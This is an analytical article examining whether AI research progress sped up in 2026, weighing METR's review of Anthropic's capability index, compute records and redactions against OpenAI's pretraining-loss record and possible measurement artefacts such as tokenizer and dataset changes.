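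Reports from staff do not establish the cause. In the April survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, because testing new ideas still takes computing power. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. In October, staff put the uplift from the best internal model at about twelve times, which would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 under the same assumption. That would explain much of METR's figure of 1.9, but the October estimate comes from emoji votes in informal polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

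### The scale and the missing evidence

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The objection to Epoch AI's index, that stretching part of the scale can remove a bend, therefore applies almost as strongly to AECI.

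AECI also mainly measures tasks whose results a computer or a marking guide can check. METR thought this might have led to an overestimate of the acceleration. But AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work, which would make 1.9 an underestimate.

Outsiders can read the scores from METR's graph and fit other lines, as dprkay did, but they cannot refit the index with different tests or another assumption about difficulty because most of the benchmarks are private. METR relied on Anthropic's scores, training records and about 15 interviews, and did not run the unreleased models itself. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

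METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to describe where the redactions affected its conclusions, but not to publish the evidence itself. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might reasonably disagree about what caused the acceleration. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

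Redaction can also change the apparent date of an acceleration. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have dated any doubling to after August.

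### Whether training compute explains the jump

METR saw Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in compute, the simplest alternative explanation to better research methods, had not caused the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but the earlier trend already included such growth, so it cannot by itself explain a steeper trend.

METR's finding does not rule out a jump caused by one unusually large model, because the growth rate of compute can stay the same over a year even if a single training run is well above the trend. dprkay points out that if Mythos Preview was on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then Opus 4.7 was probably below it. The large gap between two models announced nine days apart would then be partly due to Opus 4.7 being small, rather than Mythos being exceptionally large.

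On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds McCandlish's clarification that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms.

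These statements agree with METR's finding but do not confirm it independently, since both depend on Anthropic's records. A low total for 2026 is also not evidence about growth without the totals for earlier years. The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as could Opus 5.5. The level-shift explanation concerns those models, and testing it would require training compute figures for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has not published.

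Kaplan's figures show that a model can improve a great deal without better pretraining. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (error in predicting text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. That 10-point rise took about eight months, close to the usual pace for Claude models at the time. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without better pretraining, so a sudden rise on AECI is not by itself evidence that Anthropic had trained a larger model.

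## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026

Epoch AI and Anthropic had to join many benchmarks to cover several years of progress. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It needs no joining because the loss is measured on the same text for every model. Progress in this record speeds up about sevenfold in early 2026. But the record is almost flat in 2024, when the progress of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index sped up.

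### What log-perplexity measures

Pretraining produces a base model, which gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its loss, researchers take text from outside the training data and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually followed. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p.

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

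OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. Every model is scored on the same tokens, so comparing them requires no linking models or estimates of test difficulty. The loss is averaged over every token, which avoids the exact-match scoring that can make steady progress look like a leap. OpenAI notes that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by GPT-4, while its loss figures were still falling in late 2026.

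The record starts at GPT-3.5 because the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes their skill at predicting code a poor measure of their general ability. Later models could have a milder form of this problem. If OpenAI added more code to its training data, the drop in loss on the codebase would overstate the gain in general ability.

Pachocki attributes the mathematical results to an ability that emerged once loss was low enough. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 started to solve them. But Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi adds that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the timing doesn't show that lower loss caused the results.

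### METR's two lines

Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. From February to November the second line falls by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Subtracting the nine months that actually passed gives a jump of about four and a half years.

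The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model from November. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that model has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best released model. The difference equals about ten weeks of progress at the new rate. The delay between internal use and release could alone explain that gap, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

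The figure of seven is uncertain. METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Most of the uncertainty is in the earlier trend, because loss did not fall steadily before 2026. The table below compares METR's new rate with four simple estimates of the old rate. It dates GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

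| Earlier trend | Fall in loss | Fall per year | METR's 2026 rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.080 | 0.28 | about half as fast |
| GPT-3.5 to o3 | 0.088 | 0.037 | 4 times as fast |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 9 times as fast |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.008 | 0.004 | about 40 times as fast |

Nearly all of the fall in loss between GPT-3.5 and o3 came in the first three and a half months. That early fall was faster than anything in METR's second line, but its rate depends on the date of GPT-3.5. If the base model was ready a year before ChatGPT, the rate is 0.06 a year rather than 0.28. The last row is the least reliable because, given the rounding in GPT-4's value, the ratio could be anywhere from 25 to more than 100.

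GPT-4.5 matters even more because it was larger than the models released around it, and OpenAI then went back to smaller ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Later models such as o3 and GPT-5.2 therefore had higher losses than GPT-4.5, which flattens METR's first line.

An analyst who followed only the frontier would drop those models. Loss then falls by 0.051 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra if Astra is dated to November. The second rate is only 1.3 times the first. Progress at the frontier was still uneven, since thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. But a good part of the fall in 2026 made up for the earlier standstill.

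### Shared base models and release dates

Two of the thirteen models in the record, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, have the same loss of 0.904, probably because OpenAI built them on the same base model. If so, they are not independent measurements. Plotting the base model at both release dates adds a flat stretch to the record, even though OpenAI may not have tried to improve its pretraining in between. It would be better to plot each base model once, at its earliest known date. The plateau would then have fewer points, but it would remain because GPT-4o was barely better than GPT-4.

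Models are also released some time after pretraining ends, and a change in that delay would alter the slopes. Anthropic's chart places GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, on 8 September. The pseudonymous gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, found that solution. If so, the base model existed at least two months before its place on the chart. If the same fall of 0.117 took seven months instead of nine, the yearly rate would be 0.20 instead of 0.156.

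### Long-term investment, automation or a backlog

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Automation may therefore explain more of the progress in late 2026 than of the break in February.

Standard scaling laws do not predict such a break. They describe loss as a power law in compute, so if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall is smaller than the last. A faster fall requires either much faster growth in compute or better methods. Outsiders could separate the two if OpenAI published the pretraining compute of each base model. A stronger test would be to train small models with the 2024 and 2026 methods on equal compute. Measuring automation's contribution would also require a log of which design changes came from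 AI and how much each lowered the loss.

gw thinks that a backlog explains most of the break. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and also use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which would fit between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

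OpenAI's situation in 2025 supports this explanation. In October, Transformer reported an Epoch AI analyst's estimate that OpenAI had started the year with around 500,000 GPUs. A training run that kept up the earlier growth from one GPT model to the next would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Before anyone outside OpenAI could see the 2026 figures, Epoch AI's researchers had forecast that GPT-6 would return to larger pretraining runs.

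This overlaps with OpenAI's own account but, unlike that account, implies that loss should go back to falling more slowly once the backlog runs out. The break would then be a level shift spread over several releases, though METR's joined lines would show it as a steeper slope until enough later models came out.

gw calls the backlog the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. METR has since moved a little in this direction. After Anthropic published its own losses in December, METR wrote that they too seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The losses of OpenAI's unreleased base models from 2024 and 2025 would be the best evidence. A steady improvement in small experimental models, with no large run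 to use it, would strongly support gw.

### A possible artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI's set of unseen text is small.

One candidate is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi warns that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, the same total gives about 0.96 per token, an apparent rise of 0.05 even though the model predicts the file equally well.

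A shift of that size would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose recorded losses differ by only about 0.006. Correcting for it would make the early trend steeper, so the acceleration in the comparison from GPT-3.5 to o3 would shrink from about 4 times to 2.7. But this tokenizer change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused the fall in 2026. For a tokenizer change to explain that fall, there would have to be a second one, to shorter tokens. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token removes the problem.

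The dataset is another possible explanation, since newer models may have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would make the test easier for them. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base provides a partial check, because Microsoft ran it on the same text with the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and well below the old plateau of about 0.90. This is evidence against a fault specific to OpenAI's models, unless Microsoft also trained on OpenAI's code.

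Anthropic's losses were measured on different text from OpenAI's, so the values can't be compared directly, but the rates of decline can. In figures from 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). It then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in September, a rate of 0.031 a year, which is about 1.5 times as fast but covers only five months. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's apparent acceleration is purely an artefact, but it doesn't support an acceleration as high as sevenfold.

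Training choices can distort loss as well. Pachocki had proposed limits on AI development based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan, writing for Anthropic, objects that developers could make their loss look worse with little downside. 机器之心 lists some ways to do this, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding an extra training objective. These changes need not make the finished model any weaker. Measuring the loss per byte of all OpenAI's base models on a second dataset of ordinary text would test the dataset and tokenizer explanations together. Testing the effect of training choices would also require the settings of each run.

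### Gains that pretraining loss misses

Pretraining loss measures the base model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the gains from reasoning at length. 机器之心 lists the scores Anthropic gave four OpenAI models on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

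From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3 on AECI. Someone with only the loss record would miss the acceleration of 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and nostalgebraist traces mainly to OpenAI.

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a break in 2026 that appears in neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Besides pretraining loss, models differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and both indices let them use tokens flexibly. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of tokens in one period and mostly from better base models in another, so that the indices rose more evenly than token use or base models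 improved.

Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same tasks with a tight limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should show more of the 2026 break and less of the progress of 2024.

### The unknown floor

No model can reach a loss of zero on real code, because some of what programmers write, such as arbitrary names, is unpredictable. OpenAI does not know the lowest possible loss on its dataset. As models get closer to that minimum, it expects smaller falls in loss to correspond to larger gains in ability.

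If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable loss, and an equal fall from 0.84 to 0.76 removes 33%. If the floor is 0.70, the shares are 28% and 57%. Measuring progress by the share of avoidable loss removed would make the acceleration of 2026 larger than sevenfold, since the later models are closer to the floor. But nobody has shown that equal shares mean equal gains in ability either. The model with a loss of 0.76 solved mathematical problems that its predecessors could not, and nobody would have predicted that from either scale.
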